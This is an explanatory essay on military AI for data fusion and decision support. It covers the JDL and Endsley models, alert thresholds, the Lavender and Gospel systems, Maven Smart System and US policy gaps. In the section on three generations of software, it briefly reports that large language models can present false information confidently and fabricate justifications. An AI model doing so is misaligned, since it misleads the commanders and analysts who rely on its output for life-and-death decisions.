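# Military AI for situational awareness and data fusion: its uses and how it can mislead decision-makers

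## What situational awareness and data fusion are

Situational awareness, in military usage, means knowing what is present in an area, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Data fusion supplies much of that knowledge by combining reports from several sources into one estimate of what things are and where they are. Computers have done part of this work since at least the late 1950s, when the US Air Force's SAGE air-defence network used them to combine radar reports. Over the past decade armed forces have added artificial intelligence, first to find objects in images and signals and more recently to summarise reports and answer questions about them.

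A watch officer in the operations room of a warship sees a symbol on her screen for an aircraft forty nautical miles away, closing at 400 knots. The symbol is based on four separate items, but she sees only the symbol. The ship's radar has picked up a series of echoes. The IFF equipment (identification friend or foe, a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code) has received a civilian code. An intelligence report from that morning places two fighter aircraft at an airfield on the nearby coast. A program that analyses radar returns has attached the label "fighter", with a score of 0.8. The officer has about six minutes before the aircraft reaches the ship.

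The radar and the IFF receiver are sensors, devices that detect the energy that objects emit or reflect. The system keeps a running record, called a track, of the object's position, movement and identity, and the symbol on the display represents that track. Other ships and the headquarters ashore see the same symbol in the common operating picture, the shared display of tracks and other information that a headquarters works from.

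To combine several reports into one track, the system performs two kinds of statistical estimation that the display does not show. Registration aligns the sensors to the same coordinates and clock so that their reports can be compared. *Data Fusion Lexicon* (White, 1991), a glossary for American military engineers, lists it as "alignment". Association decides which reports belong to the same object. If the civilian code actually came from an airliner some miles behind the aircraft on the radar, the symbol combines two aircraft into one, and every later judgement based on it concerns an aircraft that does not exist.

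The 0.8 attached to the label "fighter" is a confidence score, a number the model gives with its output. Such scores are calibrated if outputs scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A model that is calibrated on its test data may not be calibrated elsewhere. If half the aircraft in the test data were fighters, the same score will be too high over a sea lane where nearly everything in the air is an airliner, because the base rate (how common the thing sought is before any evidence is considered) has changed. To judge any of this, the officer would need the provenance of each item, meaning the record of where it came from, when, and through which systems, but a symbol on a crowded screen has little room for that record.

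### Endsley's levels and the JDL levels

Two schemes dominate the literature, one about human awareness and one about data processing. The first, by the American human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, treats situational awareness as a state of knowledge in someone's mind and divides it into three levels. *Information Fusion for Situational Awareness*, a 2003 US Air Force Research Laboratory paper by Salerno, Hinman and colleagues, summarises them. Perception is noticing the status, attributes and movements of the relevant elements. Comprehension is combining those elements and judging what they mean for the person's goals. Projection is forecasting what the elements will do. Someone who misses a basic fact at the perception level is far more likely to form a wrong picture of the whole situation.

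Goals matter more than the list of levels suggests. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) illustrates the levels with an air traffic controller, who watches the same kinds of objects as the officer on the warship, but to keep them apart. The paper also treats accurate projection as the mark of an expert and adds a loop in which awareness leads to a decision and then an action, the action changes the environment, and perception starts again. For example, if the watch officer radios a warning and the aircraft turns, she then has to interpret the turn.

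The processing scheme comes from the data fusion group of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a body that coordinated research among the US armed services. The group drew up the JDL model in the late 1980s for tactical military problems. Its early definition of data fusion was long and military, ranging from "refined position and identity estimates" to assessments of threats. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), several of whom helped build or revise the model, are candid about its authority in *Evolution of the JDL Model*: "We made it up." They now prefer a broader definition of data fusion, "the process of combining data to estimate entity states", where an entity can be anything.

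The revised model has five levels. Level 0 estimates patterns in raw signals, for instance by separating the overlapping pulses of several radars. Level 1 estimates the position, speed and identity of individual objects. Level 2 estimates the relations among objects, and from these the situation they form. Level 3, originally called threat assessment, estimates courses of action and their outcomes. Level 4 evaluates the fusion system itself, checking how well its sensors are aligned and how good its estimates are.

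*Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph (Pfaff, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which a sensor network detects a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. A pattern-recognition model flags their spacing as odd, too wide for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers then hypothesise that the formation is a feint, or a screen for something more valuable such as air defences, and look for radio signals or supply vehicles that would fit either idea. Each vehicle is a level 1 object, the spacing is a level 2 relation, and the feint is a level 3 hypothesis about the enemy's intent.

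The two schemes match fairly well. The table's questions for Endsley's three levels come from McGuinness and Foy, whose work Salerno and colleagues report.

| Endsley's level | Question | JDL level | In the watch officer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What are the current facts? | 0 (signals) and 1 (objects) | The echoes form one track, forty miles out, with a civilian code |
| Comprehension | What is actually going on? | 2 (situations) | The aircraft is off the civil air route and came from the direction of the military airfield |
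| Projection | What is most likely to happen if...? | 3 (impacts, originally threats) | It will reach the ship in six minutes and may or may not attack |
| No counterpart | How well is the fusion system working? | 4 (the system itself) | Two ships' radars place the aircraft at slightly different points |

McGuinness and Foy also added a fourth level, resolution, to Endsley's three. At this level a person asks "What exactly shall I do?", which is decision-making rather than awareness.

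The correspondence is limited because the JDL levels classify what somebody or something must estimate, while Endsley's levels describe what one person knows. Steinberg and colleagues stress that people can perform any of the JDL functions. But a fusion system can also produce sound results at levels 1, 2 and 3 while the officer at the console has taken in none of them. Adding data may make this worse, since Salerno and colleagues observe that much of what a modern command system offers can act as noise for the person who has to decide.

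The word "hostile" beside a symbol shows how the levels blur. White's glossary defines identification as determining whether an unknown contact is friendly or hostile, and identity belongs to level 1, among the facts. But whether an aircraft is hostile often depends on what its crew intends to do, and the same glossary places intent at levels 2 and 3. The label may therefore include a prediction, even though it looks like an observation.

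Steinberg and colleagues warn that the level numbers do not set an order of work. They note that machine-learning methods may infer a situation directly from measurements without first identifying the objects in it. That may be efficient, but it leaves a human checker with no list of objects to compare against the sensor data. The terminology is also inconsistent. *Reclassifying Fusion*, a preprint that proposes replacing the levels, counts at least ten naming schemes in use, so "Level 2" can mean situation assessment in one document and the fusion of image features in another.

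Projection deserves the most suspicion because some of its tasks are much harder than others. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) separates predictions that rest on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions of human choices. It compares the second kind to a coin toss, where enough tosses will show that heads comes up half the time but not how the next one will land. Better sensors can tell the watch officer the aircraft's speed to the nearest knot, but not what its pilot will decide to do next.

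### Why armed forces want AI for this work

One reason is the volume of data. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into its copy of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for this purpose, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Maxar has a commercial interest in such a figure, and analysts don't need to review every image of open ocean, but there was a real shortage of analysts, and drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded footage that no one ever watched. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, the programme behind the software, has estimated that his colleagues once spent 97 per cent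 of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

The other reason is speed, which most officers discuss in terms borrowed from John Boyd, the US Air Force fighter pilot and theorist whose briefings Air University Press published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself (interprets what it has observed using what it already knows), decides and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent responding to circumstances that have already changed. The idea was less fixed than its later fame implies. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* recounts that Boyd was talking about "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s. In 1989 he still presented it as a straight line of four steps, and he didn't draw it as a loop until the 1990s.

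Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* quotes a US admiral who expressed both motives during the 2026 war with Iran. He said AI tools sift vast amounts of data so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Smarter and faster are separate claims that need separate evidence. If the orientation is wrong, a faster cycle leads people to act on the mistake sooner.

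Specialists call much of this software AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS). It uses AI to organise information, and often to rank or recommend options, for a human who decides. Human-factors researchers distinguish four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Products often span several of them. Pfaff argues that the main change for staff is the move from assembling the picture to interpreting it. Cukor's 97 per cent was surely tedious, but it also meant that somebody had handled each report and had some idea where it came from. An organisation that automates the assembly has to preserve that knowledge by other means.

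### Three generations of software

The word "AI" now covers programs that fail in quite different ways, and it helps to keep three generations apart.

Rule-based automation is the oldest kind. The US Navy's Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot missile system, which both entered service in the 1980s, can classify tracks by human-written rules. A made-up example is a rule that marks a track as a presumed enemy if it gives no IFF reply, flies above a certain speed and heads for the ship. White records "doctrine" as a term for such procedures, which govern identification, threat evaluation and track management. An investigator can usually trace a bad result to a rule that was too broad, an input that was wrong or a person who misread the display. The 1991 glossary lists if-then "production rules" as a term from artificial intelligence, though few engineers would call such rules AI now.

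Many of the famous failures involved systems of this generation. The cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 people. Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003. The false missile alarms of the Cold War also arose in systems without a trained neural network. These events are good evidence of how crews treat automated information under pressure. Writers often cite them as warnings about AI, but they are not evidence of how accurately a modern image classifier works.

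In machine learning, a program extracts patterns from examples instead of following written rules. In 2003, Salerno and colleagues described a neural-network prototype that guessed whether an enemy force would attack, retreat, feint or hold. Large-scale use on drone and satellite images came with Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Models typically struggle when the context changes. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston but might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. In principle, an operator can catch such errors. Pfaff points out that if a model labels an object as a tank, a person can check the sensor data.

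Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained on very broad collections of text and code. In military systems, analysts can ask them questions in ordinary language and use them to draft courses of action or search for patterns across thousands of detections by image-recognition software. Their output is hard to check because no sensor data can confirm in advance that a proposed plan will work, and people may still dispute an assessment of enemy intent even afterwards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that these models can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

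Newer software has also begun to contribute to incidents. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system, working from intercepted signals and open sources, led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Such incidents will be difficult to attribute to one generation of software, because a single product combines several. A conventional tracking program may merge an image classifier's detections with radar data, and a language model may then summarise the result. An error in the summary could have started at any of these stages.

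### The person at the screen

Any software's output does harm or good mainly through the people who rely on it, and they can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. A warning that reduces one of these errors in a crew may well encourage the other.

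The harm such errors do, and the time available to catch them, depend on the setting. In air defence, a crew has minutes to identify a single aircraft, which is largely a level 1 question. Target planning can take hours or months. Staff work through the targeting cycle, the process of selecting, checking, approving, striking and assessing targets, and an error may come from a database entry that was correct when someone entered it years ago but is now out of date. Strategic warning concerns whether another state is about to attack. This is a level 3 question about intentions, and such attacks are so rare that even a very good detector will produce mostly false alarms.

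## Where analysis ends and decision begins

Armed forces usually answer worries about AI by saying that the software analyses and people decide. The strength of that answer depends on where analysis stops. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way to mark the boundary. It divides a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The scheme was meant to help designers decide which parts of a job to automate, and how far.

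Military products now exist for each function. Palantir's MetaConstellation acquires information by combining feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Software from the company Primer analyses intercepted Russian audio by isolating the speech, translating it and condensing it into bullet points. Israel's Gospel system contributes to the choice of action by proposing buildings, tunnels and bridges as targets. A module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones helps carry out a choice by guiding a drone onto its target after jamming has cut the link to the operator. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes all four products, in some cases from little more than the makers' marketing.

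A designer can set each function independently, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Sheridan and William Verplank had earlier devised a ten-step scale for the choice of action. Near the bottom, the computer lists every option. Higher up, it narrows the options to a few, then suggests one, then carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the next step, the person has only a limited time to veto, and at the top the computer acts without consulting anyone. Most of what militaries call decision support is in the lower half, where nothing happens until somebody agrees to it.

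MetaConstellation both collects data and analyses it, and Palantir advertises that it can also alert users and give recommendations on request. Calling it an analytic tool is therefore accurate for some of its features but doubtful for others.

### Reasons to keep the two apart

An analytic tool leaves the choice to a person. A summary of intercepted radio traffic harms nobody until someone acts on it, and before then a colleague may object or a better report may arrive. Wood and colleagues argue that software for processing intelligence can take over much intellectual labour without displacing human judgement on the gravest questions, but that software that nominates targets may displace that judgement because it lets people hand over deciding who might die. They concede that both kinds of software can make the same mistakes at the same rate, which critics of military AI tend to miss, and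 that the difference is in how people use the output.

Analysis is also easier to check, since an analyst can compare a reported missile launcher with the image. A recommendation to strike the launcher tonight adds judgements about its military value, the danger to people nearby and the consequences of waiting, and no image can confirm those.

The legal questions differ too. When a weapon selects its own targets, lawyers need to know whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians in the conditions where it will operate, and whether the people who launched it could foresee what it would hit. With an analytic tool, an inquiry would examine what the officer who used it knew and what she did to confirm it, because the law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

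Wood and colleagues hold that most objections to weapons with limited autonomy concern reliability and predictability, while decision support raises further worries about how a display frames a choice and how readily people defer to it. These problems need different remedies. Their weapons example is the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose targeting algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that this is less than ten hours of film at cinema speed and ask whether it is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen training images vary more than neighbouring frames of a film. More and better images might improve the missile, but they would not help a staff officer who has stopped reading the evidence behind a recommendation.

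### What software settles before anyone chooses

The separation between analysis and decision weakens when the analysis determines which information reaches the person who decides. Highlighting an item leaves the others on the screen, but filtering removes them, so an officer never sees them and can't question them. Ranking has a similar effect when time is short. A team that can examine only thirty candidates before a meeting will examine the top thirty, even if a lower-ranked one deserves more attention.

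Labels cause a different problem. Wood and colleagues point out that people who don't know a region may find harmless local expressions suspicious, and that a poorly trained speech system could make the same error. An analyst who receives only the English summary would see the suspicious interpretation but not the idiom behind it. Alerts depend on conditions that someone set in advance, and MetaConstellation's users can write their own.

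*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical operation that combines several of these effects. AI agents combine intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and civilians' posts about troop movements. They produce a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, she asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The only munition available has a larger blast radius, so the software raises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target will escape.

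People make choices at every stage here, but the estimate of civilian harm is an analytical output, and the strike's lawfulness may depend on it. If the estimate is too low, the commander and the lawyer can reason without error and still approve an attack they should have refused. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

### A threshold worked through

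Alert thresholds show the effect most clearly because it can be quantified. Somebody has to pick the confidence score above which an object appears on an analyst's list. Suppose satellite images of a region show 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. At a loose threshold, the detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles, producing 495 false alarms. At a stricter threshold, it finds 70% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the other vehicles.

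| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 30 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 495 | about 50 |
| Total flagged | 585 | about 120 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are launchers | 15% | 58% |

Both columns describe the same detector. Moving from the strict setting to the loose one finds 20 more launchers but produces about 445 more false alarms, or roughly 22 for each extra launcher. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged vehicle. If a drone flies over for a closer look, 22 wasted flights may be a small loss compared with one missile fired at a city. If a flag leads more or less directly to a strike, the loose setting means attacking roughly 22 lorries, buses or tractors for each extra launcher. No one can tell from the images which setting is right, because that depends on how much of one kind of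 harm people will accept to avoid another.

The threshold also affects how carefully a team can check each vehicle. At ten minutes a vehicle, the strict list takes 20 hours to check and the loose list almost 98. A team with only 20 hours would have about two minutes for each vehicle on the loose list, and five out of six would be false alarms. That proportion would be even higher if launchers were rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the loose threshold would flag 9 of them along with about 500 other vehicles, so fewer than 2% of the vehicles on the list would be launchers.

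The analyst decides about each vehicle on her list, but not about the launchers that the threshold kept off it. Whoever set the threshold made that part of the decision for her, and may have been a commander who thought hard about the tradeoff or an engineer at a supplier who left a default value in place.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known real case is Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces used in Gaza. As Wood and colleagues describe it, Lavender is essentially a database that gives each person a risk score based on patterns of phone calls, messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address. It ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. At least one of these signals, frequent changes of address, looks unreliable, because the war has displaced most of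 Gaza's population and people often move for reasons unconnected with any armed group.

Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts. According to early reports in 2024, reviewers of its output had only seconds to decide on a strike. If so, human approval was largely a formality, and the system's ranking mostly determined the outcome. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system would nominally sit at the step where a person must approve an action, but a review of a few seconds is closer to the next step up, where the person has only a brief chance to veto it.

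Israel rejects that picture. In their account of Gospel, the companion system for structures, Wood and colleagues report Israel's position that a human operator must always approve any lethal or destructive action and that the software resembles a glorified Excel sheet. The comparison may well describe the technology accurately, but it is less reassuring about how the technology is used. If officers work down a spreadsheet of people sorted by risk score from the top, it can determine who dies as effectively as a more elaborate program.

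In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) judge that the early account of decisions made in seconds was "likely incorrect". Citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they instead hold that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. This fits their wider view that critics often blame a tool for human error, unless procedures require operators to follow its recommendations uncritically.

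Their correction is a single footnote based on one press report, so it doesn't settle the question. Both accounts may be partly right, because when commanders accept a lower confidence level, the list of names grows, leaving less time to review each one. But the remedies differ, since more reviewers or a slower pace would help only if the problem was hurried review. If the problem was the accepted confidence level, a reviewer could spend an hour on every name and still approve people on weak evidence, because the rules permitted it.

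On either account, much of the fault lies with how people chose to use the scores. Outsiders cannot judge how much also lies with the scores themselves without knowing the thresholds in force, the error rate at each one and the proportion of real combatants among the people Lavender scored. These are the same quantities required in the launcher example.

### What American rules cover

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may point out possible targets to the operator or prioritize selected ones. The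 directive therefore covers some analysis inside weapon systems, but it doesn't cover separate software at a headquarters that ranks the same targets.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways regard this as a serious gap. They think officials have given decision-support systems little scrutiny because those officials wrongly assume that software leaves human judgement intact if it only shapes the use of force and doesn't execute it. They argue that the systems increase the pace and number of decisions and that staff can't easily verify a recommendation under time pressure, so they would extend the directive to require human oversight of such software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* supports the more radical change of treating the software kill chain (the programs that connect finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right.

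The distinction between weapons and decision support has also mattered in contracts. In early 2026, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Yet Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly part of the Maven Smart System. Like a directive about weapon systems, a safeguard against use in fully autonomous weapons does not cover most decision support.

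Defenders of the present arrangement reply that the law already covers every strike, however the target was found. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* assigned responsibility to the operator and the chain of command, not the software. A commander who bombs a clinic can't excuse himself by showing that a program ranked it first. The proposed official certification of the software also carries some risk, since officers might treat it as a reason to check the output less.

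This reply deals better with responsibility than with prevention. Targeting law sets the standard for judging an attack and the people who ordered it. The directive applies much earlier, when the Pentagon designs, tests and fields a weapon, and it requires senior officials to review some systems. A programme office can't learn from a commander's legal duties how to test ranking software before soldiers receive it. Congress has ordered a standard framework for assessing AI models, but the Pentagon had not yet developed it when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote. Command responsibility is also hard to apply to thresholds. If a contractor chose the cut-off months before the strike, the commander may not know there was a choice to make.

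One Pentagon policy does extend to decision software, a 2021 memo setting out six tenets of responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, but four officials reported that their project's requirements did not align with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. These answers show that the policy binds projects only loosely. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." The sample was small and some projects were at an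 early stage, so the answers can't give a failure rate for the whole department.

NATO's principles are broader and cover AI in defence generally. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site. That wording can cover both a ranked list and a missile, but it doesn't specify how much care is appropriate for a list of 585 entries.

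On 5 June 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon, in memorandum NSPM-11, to update the American directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Press coverage up to early December mentions no published revision, though the Pentagon may have completed one without publishing it.

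The Pentagon had already changed a related document without announcing it. In April it approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to strike. Bloomberg revealed the contents in June in a report that NDTV also ran, as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both may be accurate, since the chapter concerns the future and the official was describing the present. But the targeting procedures that some may rely on to make up for the directive's limits are changing, and the latest public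 version dates from 2018.

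## The systems in use and what is known of their results

Much of the argument over American rules concerns Maven, a name shared by a programme and a software platform. The programme, Project Maven, trained image-recognition algorithms on drone video and other imagery. The platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, shows those algorithms' detections on one screen with information from many other sources. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, Google was the programme's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests about its part in AI targeting, and Palantir replaced it. The productivity figures that officials and researchers quote describe the platform, but the main public study of civilian harm covers the years before the platform's first Army test, when the algorithms were new.

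### From a drone's camera to a firing order

*Beyond Targeting*, a CSET report by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), defines an AI decision-support system by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. In a made-up case that illustrates each function, a drone films a lorry parked under trees thirty kilometres behind the front, with what may be rocket tubes on its back.

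The system ingests the video along with satellite images, intelligence reports, weather data and the positions of friendly units. It may also take in social media posts and messages from military chat rooms. Image-recognition software marks the lorry as a possible launcher. According to a Palantir product sheet cited by the newsletter writer theiceman in *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*, the Maven component that does this kind of work can search hundreds of kilometres of imagery at once and pass what it finds to separate target-management tools. Ingesting data also involves linking related items, so the software might connect the lorry, rightly or wrongly, to a two-day-old report of rocket fire from the same wood.

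The system uses these linked records to give each user information suited to their job. An artillery officer at a corps headquarters sees the lorry marked as a likely threat, with a priority and a list of the friendly units best placed to hit it. A supply planner using the same data sees which of those units will soon run short of ammunition. By the time the lorry appears on the artillery officer's map, the software has moved from analysing information to suggesting an action.

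"Enable" means that users can build their own displays and workflows, and can set steps to run in parallel or one after another. One headquarters might send the lorry's case to its lawyer only after an analyst has confirmed what the lorry is. Another might have both work on the case at once, which saves minutes, but the lawyer may then be assessing a description that the analyst is about to correct. Two headquarters with identical software can therefore have different safeguards, and reviewing the software alone would not reveal the difference.

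Once a person approves the strike, Maven automatically sends the target's details and the order to fire to the chosen artillery unit. It connects directly to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which the US Army and Marine Corps use to command their guns and rocket launchers, so nobody has to retype the coordinates. This saves time and probably improves accuracy, since people get digits wrong when they retype them. But if the coordinates were wrong to begin with, they now reach the launcher without anyone having to read them on the way.

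Sharing puts the lorry on other authorised users' screens. The software can filter or edit what each user receives, according to security classification and release rules, and can send less data to users with slow connections. An allied headquarters might see the lorry but not the secret intercept that made an American analyst doubt it was a launcher.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a cycle in which more data make the AI tools more useful, and more useful tools lead people to ask for still more data. They count this as a strength, and it is one for someone searching for a launcher. It also makes the picture depend on a growing number of feeds, each with its own faults, and no single user could probably know them all.

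### From one corps to every command

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps ran its first experiment with Maven Smart System in August 2020. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan said it showed "the art of the possible", though the test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the Pentagon signed a five-year contract in May 2024 to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a specialised field. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it had 20,000 active users in 2025, and by early 2026 every combatant command had licences. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding,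 according to the commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

Licences and user accounts measure adoption, but not how heavily a headquarters relies on the software or for which decisions. American officials have rarely connected it with particular strikes. In 2024, however, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of one night's air strikes. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* describes this as probably the first public statement of its kind by the US military. Moore said the command used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats", which leaves open how many of the possible threats people rejected.

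### Ukraine, Israel, NATO and China

Ukraine's Delta is more like a shared map than a list of targets. It combines drone video, satellite images and observers' reports, and shows enemy positions to units in the field as well as to headquarters. Many users therefore add to the map as well as read it, and a soldier near the front may be able to see for herself that a symbol is out of date.

Israel's Gospel has the narrower purpose of proposing structures to attack. It draws on intelligence from many sources, and its users are the staff who prepare targets for the Israeli military. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Delta, Gospel and Lavender together because they all use data, software and AI to turn varied intelligence into support for decisions, usually about targets. The grouping is fair, but an error in Gospel puts a building on a list of proposed targets rather than misplacing a symbol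 on a map, as an error in Delta does.

NATO bought Maven in March 2025 for Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe, its top military command, after a procurement of only six months. NATO's version combines data from satellites, radar and other sensors for officers there. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) reports NATO's statement that the system was fully technically capable on 22 June 2026. The article also gives conflicting reports about the price: that neither side has disclosed it, and that Palantir won a tender worth 480 million euros.

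Although NATO bought Maven for a joint headquarters, Germany and France have declined to adopt it for their own forces because they worry about depending on an American supplier. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that in April the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out a purchase and told *Handelsblatt* that private employees could not have access to a national military database. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, replied in October that customers have full operational control and that neither the company nor the US government can switch the system off. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and even if he is right, an ally could still lose access to some of the American satellite images that make the software useful.

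The evidence about China is much thinner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco refer to Chinese "experimentation" with decision-support systems at the strategic and tactical levels. An experiment is weaker evidence than a system with known users, and it doesn't show which sources a working Chinese system combines or which commanders depend on it. Comparisons that place China ahead or behind are therefore uncertain.

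### Air defence, ammunition and air tasking

Most of the public record concerns targeting, but the same functions suit any staff work that involves many reports and a recurring decision. For a unit defending against missiles and drones, a decision-support system can list possible airborne threats and the friendly units able to intercept them. Patriot and Aegis already do parts of this. A regional commander could use the same kind of system to look for unusual patterns in an adversary's behaviour, though this is a much harder problem. Maven also helps staff assess damage after a strike.

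Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe in detail two further uses that have been proposed but are not in service. The first is ammunition supply. Artillery units that find and hit targets faster also run out of shells sooner. Units now send in periodic reports of what they have, what they have used and what they expect to need over the next 24 to 72 hours, and planners coordinate deliveries by voice, email and chat. Maven already holds the list of planned targets and could use it to forecast demand. If it also had stock levels and the locations of lorries and depots, it could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review.

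The stock reports are the weak point, as they have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Software that combines poor reports will distribute them faster and present them more neatly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge this and cite an Army project that aims to make the reporting more accurate. They conclude that the main obstacle in both of their cases is access to data, much of which is kept in slides and spreadsheets at individual units, and that writing the software is easier.

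Their second proposal concerns the air tasking cycle, the process by which an American-led force plans a day's air missions. It starts 72 hours before the first aircraft takes off. Planners agree a list of targets, match each to a weapon and each weapon to an aircraft, and then add crews, escorts, tankers, radio frequencies and call signs. A cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets, and it is hard to move a few dozen of them forward by a day or two if a commander wants to. This repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as one of the two authors saw firsthand. A decision-support system could keep one target list for everyone, assign aircraft with the kind of scheduling algorithm that parcel companies use, and draft the orders.

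Besides allowing a faster response, a shorter cycle would reduce the risk that a target has changed since planners checked it. But during some of the 72 hours, other people also have a chance to notice a mistake. Whether a faster process would be safer depends on whether it cuts time spent copying figures between spreadsheets or time spent looking at the target.

### What the productivity figures measure

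The most quoted claim for Maven is that 20 people now do the work of 2,000. It compares a targeting team at XVIII Airborne Corps in 2022 with the personnel who did such work during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory publicised the claim after studying the corps together in 2024. A later report by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco uses it as the standard that other applications might reach, but does not independently confirm it, since Probasco also worked on the earlier CSET research.

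The two teams worked nineteen years apart and in different circumstances. Sensors, communications and ordinary office software all improved in that time, so it would be a mistake to credit AI with the whole hundredfold reduction in staff. More importantly, the comparison covers only staff numbers. It does not include how many targets the teams identified correctly, how many they missed, or how many civilians were nearby. The team of 20 may have made fewer mistakes than the team of 2,000, since long chains of messages introduce errors. It may also have made more, if some of the 1,980 additional people in the larger team caught others' errors in the course of their work.

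Later figures concern speed. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), drawing on reporting by *The Intercept*, says that a Maven exercise in 2024 had a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each operator, which implies a team of 20. This was a goal rather than a result, but it shows how the people who ran the exercise meant to use the time that the software saved. In 72 seconds, an operator can look at an image and a label but cannot find out who lives in the building.

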